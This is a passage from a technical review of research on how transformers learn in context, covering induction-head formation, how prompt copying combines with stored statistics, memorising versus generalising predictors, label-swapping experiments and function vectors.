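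To study the delay, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix, trained the model only on trigger outputs, and froze chosen matrices for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs. Early in training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the induction head returns a blend of the whole sequence. That blend always contains the correct output, while any other character is there only by chance. This lets the output matrix link each copied character to its own logit, although the predictions are still poor. Attending to the right position then lowers the loss, so the key matrices can start learning. The second-layer key matrix was easier to learn before the first-layer one than after it. They prove that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps in this order, one per matrix, can produce the whole circuit.

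Copying developed more slowly with fewer triggers, with rare characters as fixed triggers, and with random triggers. A model trained on outputs that followed the Shakespeare statistics was less accurate on test sequences with other outputs, while training on outputs drawn uniformly gave good accuracy on both kinds of sequence.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why the previous-token step can appear suddenly. They analysed one attention layer that must output the preceding token at each position, and calculated which attention pattern is best as the training set grows. With softmax attention, spreading attention evenly remains the best solution until there are about 300 training sequences. Attending to the previous token then becomes better, and the loss drops sharply. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the previous-token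 pattern grows gradually. Networks trained with a standard optimiser behaved as the theory predicted. However, the theory describes the effect of more data, so it explains a sudden change during a single training run only by analogy.

### Adding the two contributions

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) uses a similar construction to calculate what happens when the prompt and the global statistics favour different tokens. Suppose the prompt ends in $q$, which has occurred $n$ times before, and that $v$ followed it $f(v)$ of those times.

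If the links in the first-layer key matrix are strong, every position carries a clean marker for the token before it. The query from $q$ then matches the markers at exactly $n$ positions, all equally well. If the second layer's links are also strong, the softmax gives each of these positions $1/n$ of the attention and the rest of the prompt almost none. Since $f(v)$ of the positions hold $v$, the share of $v$ in the copied mixture is $f(v)/n$. The output matrix multiplies that share by its own strength, $\tau$, and the feed-forward layer adds the global term:

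$$\text{logit}(v)\approx\log\pi(v\mid q)+\tau\,\frac{f(v)}{n}$$

(There is a small correction if the prompt also begins with $q$.)

For example, suppose the global probability of $a$ after $q$ is 0.6 and that of $b$ is 0.01, but in the prompt $a$ follows $q$ a quarter of the time and $b$ three quarters. The global term favours $a$ by $\log 60$, or 4.09 nats, and the prompt term favours $b$ by $0.5\tau$, so $b$ becomes more likely than $a$ once $\tau$ exceeds about 8.2.

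| $\tau$ | Logit of a | Logit of b | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −4.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.49 | −1.61 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 8.2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 2.49 | 4.39 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

This rule adds logits, which multiplies each global probability by $e^{\tau f(v)/n}$. Because $\tau$ is part of the weights, training determines how much the prompt affects the prediction.

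The strong links keep attention from spreading over the whole prompt, as it did when Wang and Sato gave every link a strength of one. In a prompt of 256 tokens, their formula for that case adds less than 0.01 nats to the logit of a token that came after $q$ once, whereas a global probability of 0.1 contributes −2.3 nats.

Whether global knowledge in this model can promote a token or only suppress it depends on an arbitrary constant. Wang and Sato remark that it only suppresses unsuitable tokens, because the logarithm of a probability can't be above zero. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so adding $\log 65$, or 4.17, to every stored entry leaves the predictions unchanged. The global term is then +3.66 for $a$ and −0.43 for $b$. On this scale, which compares each token with a uniform guess over 65 characters, global knowledge strongly promotes $a$.

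The predictions do depend on how pairs that never occur in training are handled. Their global probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of copying could make the model predict them. Wang and Sato substitute a small positive number for the zero. If that number is one in a thousand, a new token that came after $q$ every time in the prompt outscores $a$ once $\tau$ exceeds 6.4, and if it is one in a million, $\tau$ has to exceed 13.3.

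### One example or a hundred

The formula uses only the share of $q$'s earlier occurrences that were immediately followed by $b$, not the number of occurrences. With $\tau$ at 8.2, a single "qb" in the prompt raises the probability of $b$ from 1% to 97%, and a hundred have the same effect.

Bayesian updating would distinguish the two cases. Suppose $q$ has a one in ten chance of being a trigger in this sequence. If $q$ is a trigger, its output is $b$ with probability 1/65. Otherwise, $b$ comes next with probability 0.01. After one "qb", the odds that $q$ is a trigger are 1/9 × 1.54, or 0.17, and the probability of another $b$ is about 15%. A second "qb" is certain if $q$ is a trigger and has a 1% chance otherwise, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability of $b$ to about 95%.

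A trigger has only one output per sequence, so a single counterexample would undo all of this. In the worked example, both $a$ and $b$ came after $q$, so an ideal predictor for the task of Bietti and colleagues would conclude that $q$ is an ordinary character and return to the probabilities 0.6 and 0.01. But the formula still gives $b$ three quarters of $\tau$.

The formula can also raise a token's probability when the token follows $q$ less often in the prompt than it does globally. In the prompt, $a$ came after $q$ only 25% of the time, compared with 60% globally. Treating the prompt as a sample of what tends to follow $q$ would lower the estimate for $a$. At $\tau=4$ the formula raises it to 0.73, because $a$ gains logits for appearing at all, while the many tokens that never appeared gain nothing.

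These differences matter less with fixed triggers. The model has already learned which characters are triggers, one example is enough to reveal the output, and every later example repeats it.

### A test with conflicting pairs

The formula describes weights that Wang and Sato chose by hand. They also trained a two-layer model with about two million weights to see whether it behaved similarly. Its training text paired capital cities with countries, as in "Tokyo Japan", using a vocabulary of 232 words. To make the global statistics less certain, they gave each capital ten false partners, each appearing between 1% and 10% as often as the true one. As before, every sequence had a few triggers with outputs of their own.

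The test used a capital, A, and two words, B1 and B2, that had never been paired with it in the global statistics. Each prompt repeated "A B1" several times, then "A B2" several times, and ended with A. The number of repetitions of each pair varied across 1,000 prompts.

The model predicted B1 more often as the number of "A B1" pairs grew, and its preference switched from B2 to B1 when the counts of "A B1" and "A B2" were nearly equal. That fits the formula, in which only the shares matter. B2 always came later in the prompt, so a model that strongly favoured recent pairs would have switched at some other point. Such a prompt could not occur in the training text, because a trigger has one output and an ordinary A is never followed by either word, so the test shows how the circuit handles evidence that was absent from training.

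Sometimes the model predicted a partner of A from the global statistics instead of B1 or B2. This happened more often when the counts were equal, as the formula implies. Suppose the best global answer leads B1 and B2 by 6 nats before any copying, and $\tau$ is 8. If B1 came after A every time, it gains 8 nats and leads by 2. If B1 and B2 split the occurrences equally, each gains only 4 nats, and the global answer still leads by 2.

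Global answers were also more common when nearly all the pairs were of one kind, which is harder to explain. Wang and Sato suggest that the global term for B1 may be so low that even a full share can't make up for it, while the term for B2 is high enough. But in their construction, two pairs that never occurred in training have the same global term, so a global answer should be least likely when nearly all the pairs in the prompt are of one kind. The trained model must therefore have stored something that the construction leaves out.

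### Where the clear picture blurs

Random triggers complicate even the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, where every matrix has a known role. To check those roles during training, they measured how many of the expected pairs each matrix could recall, and how closely the feed-forward matrix alone reproduced the global statistics. Both measures improved at first, but later in training the output matrix and the feed-forward matrix began to compete, and each drifted slightly from its predicted contents.

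Bietti and colleagues suggest that this happens because the feed-forward matrix can learn to adjust the prediction according to the character that the induction head has just copied. The matrix comes after the head and reads the same residual stream, so its input includes that character. The adjustment helps the model decide whether the current character is a trigger. A matrix that does this stores more than global statistics, so removing it would also remove part of the model's response to the prompt.

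The trained model's behaviour also departs from simple addition. According to Bietti and colleagues, it usually favoured the copied character, but tended to follow the global predictions when that character was among the top ones. If the logits simply added, a copied character that is also globally likely should have the highest logit. The Bayesian calculation comes closer to what they observed. Seeing $b$, which has a global probability of 0.01, after $q$ multiplies the odds that $q$ is a trigger by 1.54. Seeing $a$, which has a global probability of 0.6, reduces those odds to about a fortieth, because $a$ was likely to follow anyway.

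Different weights can also implement the same copying step. Bietti and colleagues gave every position its own vector, so the first-layer key matrix had to store a separate link for each pair of neighbouring positions. Wang and Sato show that these links are weaker at later positions. When they trained such a model on sequences of 256 characters, it failed to store most of the links beyond position 128. A version that encoded only the distance between positions stored over 90% of the links it needed. They also prove that a three-layer transformer can form an induction head with no positional information in its input, by using its first layer to compute the positions.

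A real transformer has many heads per layer, and several may learn to copy. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models without MLPs to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. All eight heads in the model's second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, to roughly 98%. Keeping that head and removing the other seven also gave about 98%. The heads were largely redundant, and ablating them one at a time would not reveal this. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token and connected many-to-many with the induction heads, so no single pair of heads could count as the circuit.

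### Attention and feed-forward layers in larger models

The two-layer construction suggests that, in general, attention copies from the prompt while the feed-forward layers supply learned associations. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested this in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, first in a small model and then in pretrained ones.

The small task has a single trigger. Half the time, the character after it is the sequence's own output. The other half, it is a generic character that is the same in every sequence, just as "the" can follow "to" in almost any text. The full two-layer model predicted the generic character about half the time, matching its training data. With the second MLP removed, it predicted the sequence's own output with a probability of about 0.98. The induction head had learned to attend to earlier copies of that output and skip the generic character,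 so nearly all knowledge of the generic character was in the second MLP.

Chen and colleagues trace the split to the first steps of training. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, and the generic character comes next half the time, so the layer can learn the link between them from a modest number of sequences. Attention starts out spread over the whole sequence, which mixes the trigger's contribution with those of the other tokens. They prove that in a simplified one-layer model, the attention layer's value matrix needs a number of sequences roughly proportional to the vocabulary size to learn the same link reliably. By then the feed-forward layer has learned it, and attention is left to learn the output that changes from sequence to sequence.

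A model without feed-forward layers still learns both copying from the prompt and word-pair statistics. Its value matrix stores the generic character along one weak direction and the copying links along the others, so removing the weak direction leaves clean copying. Attention layers can therefore store global associations, but in this task they usually don't because the feed-forward layers learn them first.

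For pretrained models, Chen and colleagues used LASER, a technique that breaks a weight matrix into a sum of outer products and keeps only the largest. They applied it to MLP matrices in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. After the truncation, "the" fell to 0.03 and "Spain" rose to 0.30. They also tried 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. At one point in training, the truncation raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. Like the small models, Pythia learned to predict "the" first, from about the tenth training step, and began to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000 steps.

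Only the sentences about names test whether an answer comes from the prompt or the weights. The model can copy "Mary" from the prompt, but "Spain" isn't there, so the model must have learned in pretraining that Madrid is in Spain. Chen and colleagues count predicting "Spain" as reasoning from context because it depends on combining "Madrid" with "located in", whereas "the" could follow from "in" alone. By that definition, the Madrid example separates specific answers from generic ones, but both come from the weights.

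The results were mixed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved before and after the truncation, with one or eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

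The removed parts of the MLPs evidently help the models use a longer prompt, as well as holding generic associations that compete with it. Taking them out made all three models less accurate with four examples and with eight, which should not happen if those parts held only generic associations.

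## Recognising a familiar source and estimating a new one

In Bietti and colleagues' task, the global statistics were the same in every sequence. Real training text comes from many sources with different statistics, so a model must infer from the prompt which ones apply. A memorising predictor treats the prompt as coming from one of the sources in its training data, and weights those sources by how well each explains the prompt. A generalising predictor estimates the source's statistics from the prompt, assuming only that the source is of the same general kind as those in training.

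Suppose the training data came from two urns. Urn A is 80% red, urn B is 20% red, and the other balls are blue. Somebody now draws 12 red balls and 8 blue ones, putting each ball back before the next draw, which fits neither urn well. The memorising predictor averages the contents of the urns, weighted by their probability given the draws:

$$M(a)=\sum_{z=1}^{D}p(z\mid\text{draws})\;p_z(a)$$

Here $D$ is the number of urns in the training data and $p_z(a)$ is the share of colour $a$ in urn $z$. Each red ball favours A by 4 to 1 and each blue ball favours B by the same ratio, so the four extra red balls make the odds $4^4$, or 256 to 1, for A. The predicted chance of red is therefore almost exactly 80%, the share of red in urn A.

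The generalising predictor starts by treating every mix of colours as equally likely. Bayesian updating then amounts to counting the balls and adding one imaginary ball of each colour:

$$G(a)=\frac{n_a+1}{n+m}$$

where $n_a$ of the $n$ draws had colour $a$ and there are $m$ colours. This gives 13/22, or 59%.

| Draws | Share of red | Memorising prediction | Generalising prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
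| 4 red, 1 blue | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 12 red, 8 blue | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Five draws are enough for the memorising predictor to get close to the right answer if the balls come from A. But if they come from a new urn that is 60% red, even a hundred draws don't help it. Its forecast of 80% red gives an average loss of 0.78 nats per ball, which is worse than the 0.69 from a fifty-fifty guess.

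Transformers can fail in the same way. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained one-layer transformers on what amount to urns with 64 colours. With 32 urns in the training data, the model matched the memorising predictor on those urns, but its loss on new urns stayed above that of a uniform guess. With 8,192 urns, it followed the generalising predictor on both known and new urns. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the word "memorising" misleading, because the predictor stores the urns, not the training sequences, and predicts fresh draws from a known urn very well. Xie and colleagues' theory describes this kind of predictor, since the theory requires the prompt's concept to be one of those in pretraining.

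### Loss against complexity

Between these extremes, transformers shift from one predictor to the other as the number of sources and the length of training change, as Wurgaft and colleagues found in three settings.

| Setting | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next ball from an urn | identify one of the training urns | count the colours so far |
| Predict the next output of a noisy linear rule | identify one of the training rules | fit a new rule to the examples |
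| Label a noisy copy of an item in the context | recall the item's label from training | use the label given in the context |

Their formula averages the two predictions, with a weight $w$ on memorising that depends on the number of training steps, $N$:

$$\hat p=w\,M+(1-w)\,G$$

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training sequences. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. The loss term grows during training, while the complexity term stays fixed and favours the simpler generalising predictor.

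Suppose the loss term is $0.2\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ steps and the complexity term is 20. The two predictors then have equal weight at 10,000 steps. The weight on memorising rises quickly, from 12% at 8,100 steps to 88% at 12,100. If extra sources double the complexity term, the weights become equal at 40,000 steps instead.

The formula has three fitted constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and one set of values covers the checkpoints of 11 training runs. The formula does not use the transformers' weights, but it explained 97% of the variance in their predictions for linear regression and matched 92% of their answers in classification. For urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. These figures are averages over models with different widths, context lengths and problem sizes.

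The formula uses the same $w$ for every prompt, a limitation that these scores don't reveal. In the urn example, an urn of unknown mix is about 8,500 times more likely than A or B to produce 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. A forecaster that allowed for both possibilities would abandon the memorising prediction, but the formula still gives that prediction the weight set in training. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on sequences from the training sources and acknowledge that it still needs to be extended to new sources.

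### Why variety helps and long training can hurt

The formula accounts for two earlier findings. Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on few regression tasks memorise them, while those trained on enough tasks can solve new ones. Each additional task adds to what the memorising predictor must store but doesn't make the generalising predictor more complex. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar split, in which the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many.

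Also in 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can emerge and then fade if training continues. In the formula, the loss term eventually outgrows the complexity term. Wurgaft and colleagues saw even models trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorising, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim that longer training only brings such models closer to generalising.

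Cagnetta and Christensen derive the timing for urns without fitting any constants. Storing $D$ urns with $m$ colours takes $D(m-1)$ numbers, and an ideal learner's excess loss is about that count divided by twice the number of training tokens. For 512 urns with 32 colours, the count is 15,872. At 128 draws per sequence, 124 training sequences contain that many tokens, and 1,240 sequences reduce the excess loss to 0.05 nats. The counting rule takes only about $m^2$ numbers, here 1,024, regardless of how many urns there are, so a model can learn it earlier. The transformers they trained followed both scales. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must fade as the training data grows, unless something limits the model's size or its training.

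The mechanisms behind the two predictors in a weighted average can share parts, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They adapted the task from their 2024 study of induction heads, in which a two-layer transformer labels a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. In the new version, each of 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the matching example in the prompt or recall it from training.

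Swapping the two labels in the prompt tested whether the model relied on the prompt or on its training. Early in training the model gave the swapped label, and by the end it gave the one it had learned in training. Even then, it scored barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. Its final strategy was a hybrid that used what it had learned in training to choose among the labels in the prompt.

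The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch, and they copied a label from the prompt both before and after it. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position, which changed which label the second layer selected. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints behaved much as they had before, except those from the very start of training.

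The shared layer also helps in-context learning to emerge. Models trained from scratch on labels that changed in every prompt, so that only copying could work, got stuck on a long plateau. They learned quickly when given the trained second layer from the ordinary run. In this task too, in-context learning doesn't always fade. It persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one when the matching example was the same image as the character to classify. An identical image makes copying as reliable as recall, so further training no longer favours recall.

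### Four circuits for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced circuits for both kinds of predictor in one architecture. Their sources were ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one, so each chain is defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and it learned four strategies.

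| Strategy | Calculation | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Counting states | how often each state has occurred | attention 1 averages the sequence, and MLP 1 produces the logits |
| Counting pairs | how often each state has followed the current one | the two attention layers form an induction head, with help from the MLPs |
| Recognising by states | which training chain has these state frequencies | attention 1 averages the sequence, and both MLPs retrieve that chain's transitions |
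| Recognising by pairs | which training chain makes these transitions | attention 1 fetches the previous state, MLP 1 encodes the pair, attention 2 averages the codes, and MLP 2 retrieves the transitions |

Every model began by counting states. Models trained on few chains then recognised the chains by their states, and gradually came to recognise them by pairs of states. Models trained on many chains switched abruptly to counting pairs. Models trained on an intermediate number counted pairs for a while, then gradually switched to recognising the chains.

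Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating each connection between components in turn, then cutting all the unimportant ones at once. With small corrections, the remaining circuits kept much of the full models' performance. However, the circuit for recognising by pairs came from a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, it needed many more connections, so the tracing is incomplete for those models.

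A second experiment supports the main idea of that circuit even in those models. Gibson and colleagues call the average that attention 2 computes a task vector. They copied it from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another's. The model then made its predictions by applying the first chain's transition table to the second sequence's current state. The task vector therefore carries the chain's identity, while the current state reaches MLP 2 separately. Linear decoders trained on the task vectors also recovered the chain's identity better than the transition counts.

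MLP 1 is essential for recognising a source by its pairs of states, because the pairs need a nonlinear code. If each pair's code were just a vector for the earlier state plus a vector for the later one, AB and BA would have the same average code as AA and BB, so the average couldn't distinguish them.

Gibson and colleagues also built a minimal model for each way of handling pairs. Their model for counting pairs used attention layers with only eight adjustable numbers apart from the positional weights, and it reproduced the full transformer's long plateau and sudden improvement. During the plateau, training strengthens attention to the previous state because the chains have a slight tendency to return to the state they have just left. When the researchers removed that tendency from the data, this attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory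 predicted.

The other minimal model encodes pairs, averages the codes and decodes the result, so it can't form an induction head. When trained on few chains, it memorised them, as expected. With many chains and a task vector of roughly 100 entries, enough to hold a whole transition table, it predicted new chains about as well as the pair-counting rule. The same circuit can therefore recognise old sources or estimate new ones, so finding it in a model does not show which one the model is doing.

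### Two boundaries

Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains never formed the induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race between the memorising circuit and the induction head. Whichever predicts well first lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal for the other. Of 64 models trained on exactly 94 chains from different random starts, some formed the head early and the others never did. Slowing the growth of previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the boundary. A limit on storage can't explain that shift, because the slowdown didn't change what the network could store. Telling MLP 2 which chain had produced each sequence sped up memorising and raised the boundary about tenfold.

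Above the other boundary, at about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect that a model will never memorise, however long it trains. They estimated this boundary from how steeply the delay before memorising rises with the number of chains. They got a similar figure, about 5,000, from the falling share of chains that a model memorises. Both figures are extrapolations, since no finite run can show that a model will never memorise.

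Retrieval seems to set the limit. In the minimal model, adding a second hidden layer to MLP 2 raised the boundary from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding a layer to MLP 1 made almost no difference. This fits Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion that in-context learning must eventually fade, because they assume a learner with enough capacity to store every source.

### Language models and unlisted sources

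The memorising predictor can't be calculated for a language model, because nobody can list the sources in its pretraining text or say exactly what counts as one. A chess column in a French newspaper might be one source or a blend of several. The number $D$, which determines both boundaries for Markov chains, therefore has no clear value for a language model.

The token counts of Cagnetta and Christensen suggest that the same language model could recognise common sources and estimate rare ones. The training text contains far more English news than a model needs to learn its statistics, but this isn't true of a source that appears in a single document. Applying the result to language models goes well beyond the theory's assumptions, though. In the theory, all urns appear equally often and have unrelated contents, whereas a new kind of text usually shares grammar and vocabulary with familiar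 ones.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) report some evidence from a pretrained model in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They first trained a small transformer on interleaved segments of several number series, with an arbitrary label before each segment. When a label came back, its series resumed. The model needed the label to predict the first item after it, but could predict later items from the numbers alone. It learned to continue a series well before it learned to restart one. Swapping in another series' label spoiled the first prediction but barely affected the later ones. By pruning the model, they found that 200 of its 32,936 connections were enough to predict the first item and 40 were enough for the second, with no connections shared between the two circuits.

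Daniels and colleagues then tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, on translation from English to Spanish. Each prompt had two worked examples. When the labels were just "X:" and "Y:", accuracy on the first token of the translation stayed low until about 50,000 training steps and then rose sharply. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When the labels named the two languages, the gap between the two tokens disappeared.

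The earlier checkpoints could therefore begin a translation, but two examples with meaningless labels weren't enough to make them do so. Daniels and colleagues measured this difference only in behaviour, on 100 samples per checkpoint, and traced circuits only in the small model. Both kinds of prompt also rely on Spanish learned in pretraining, so the results compare two ways of identifying a familiar task and don't show how well OLMo could estimate an unfamiliar one.

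## Recognising a task and learning a new mapping from examples

The OLMo checkpoints in the translation test had already learned some Spanish, so the examples only had to show which task to do. This is task recognition, in which the examples select an ability the model acquired in pretraining. In task learning, the examples supply a mapping the model could not have learned in pretraining, such as using "bar" as the label for complaints.

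Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define recognition by the information it leaves out. A model that only recognises tasks uses the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ in the demonstrations, but not which label goes with which input:

$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\})$$

Suppose two models are given a prompt like the one with the restaurant reviews, ending in a complaint. One model can only recognise tasks, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would leave its prediction unchanged. The other can only learn from the pairs and knows nothing about the label words.

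| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | bad | bad |
| Random | bad | good or bad, by chance |
| Arbitrary (foo and bar) | foo or bar, by chance | bar |
| Exchanged | bad | good |

Correct labels can't distinguish the two models, but each of the other conditions can.

The distinction between recognising a task and learning a new mapping is less clear in a real model. Pretraining text includes surveys that code answers with letters and sarcastic reviews that call bad things good, so a model might recognise "sentiment with the labels swapped" as a familiar task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

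### Random labels

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min, Lyu and colleagues. They tested six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

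With two labels, about half of the random ones are still correct, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

Other changes often did more harm. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

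Two features of the experiment may make the labels look less important than they are. Min and colleagues note that three of the models were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when they predicted labels directly, and bad labels can't lower a score much when it is already near chance. The scores also depend only on the model's top answer, so they stay the same if random labels lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6.

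Kossen, Gal and Rainforth therefore measured probabilities as well as accuracy in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They tested LLaMA and Falcon models on 100 random sets of demonstrations per setting. Even with the longest prompts, the models usually predicted exchanged labels significantly worse than ordinary ones, so many examples weren't enough to cancel the preference from pretraining.

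### Exchanged and arbitrary labels in larger models

Wei and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, giving each model 16 demonstrations per class. They swapped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy hardly changed for small models, and fell only to chance for even the largest original GPT-3 model.

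Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" also hurt small models more than large ones. On a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override word meanings emerges with model size. The PaLM models are the best evidence because they differ only in size. The OpenAI models are weaker evidence because OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of several of them, including text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues count the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models.

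Training on instructions had mixed effects. With foo and bar as labels, the instruction-trained version of the smallest PaLM was 9.6% more accurate than the original. When every label was swapped, no instruction-trained version scored below chance, while the original PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%.

Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. They tested recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with digits. They reassigned the digits for each prompt because even "0" has a negative association.

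Accuracy with random labels hardly depended on model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. Accuracy with digits as labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 did as well with digits as with the correct words. Learning improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

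The largest GPT-3 could therefore learn a new mapping, although in the tests by Wei and colleagues it couldn't follow one that contradicted the labels' ordinary meanings. These results are compatible because digits have little meaning for the demonstrations to override.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the abilities to recognise a task and to learn a new mapping from examples compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

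### What newer models do

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the random-label test on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including versions of Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy on 16 classification datasets taken from Min and colleagues depended strongly on the share of correct labels, so the claim that labels barely matter fails even for these small, recent models. Extra demonstrations made the models worse when no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, and helped most of the models when three quarters were correct.

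With exchanged labels, all seven models did better than they had without demonstrations, but this doesn't mean they usually gave the exchanged label. For example, if demonstrations reduce how often a model gives the ordinary label from 70% to 55%, its score on exchanged labels rises from 30% to 45%, but it still gives the ordinary label more often.

In Gao and Gao's tests, Qwen3-4B slightly favoured the swapped label on average. So a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of weights to offset the labels' ordinary meanings, at least for the simple classes tested.

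### Function vectors

If recognising a task means selecting a stored ability, something in the model's activations should represent which ability was selected. Two groups found a candidate in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called it a task vector, and Todd, Li and colleagues called it a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Todd and colleagues extract the vector as follows, using a task that asks for opposites as an example.

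1. Run the model on many prompts with demonstrations such as "hot -> cold". For each attention head $h$, average its output at the final token over these prompts. Call the average $\bar a_h$.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt so that the demonstrations no longer show the task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde x$ with one head's output replaced by its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

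$$\text{effect}(h)=p(y\mid\tilde x,\;a_h:=\bar a_h)-p(y\mid\tilde x)$$

3. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the small set of heads $\mathcal A$ with the largest average effects.
4. Add up the averages of those heads for the task:

$$v=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h$$

Adding $v$ to the residual stream at the end of the prompt "fast ->", which contains no demonstrations, makes the model more likely to answer "slow". The vector is an average over prompts with many different answers, so it mostly represents what those prompts have in common, the task of giving opposites. The knowledge that "slow" is the opposite of "fast" comes from the weights.

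Choosing the heads requires intervening on every head in the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) avoids this search by selecting the heads whose average output on a task differs most from a general prediction. It also builds the vector from those differences instead of the raw averages. Seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same between different sets of prompts.

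Function vectors work better for some tasks than others. Wang, Tse and Zhu (Findings of ACL 2026) compared 17 datasets that they class as retrieving stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, with the 16 classification datasets, which they class as understanding knowledge given in the context. Adding the average outputs of the top heads to prompts without demonstrations clearly improved retrieval in most models. The gains in classification were smaller and erratic, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse. In all but one model, the two groups of tasks mostly depended on different heads.

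The datasets do not divide as neatly as the names of the two groups suggest. The retrieval group includes capitalising a word, which requires no fact about the world, and the context group includes classifying sentiment, which requires word meanings learned in pretraining. The groups also differ in how consistent their answers are, since France has one capital but people disagree about whether a post is hateful. The results show that function vectors work better for tasks with a definite rule for each input than for noisy classification, but the source of the knowledge is only one possible reason.

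### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, well beyond literal copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this by comparing induction heads with function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

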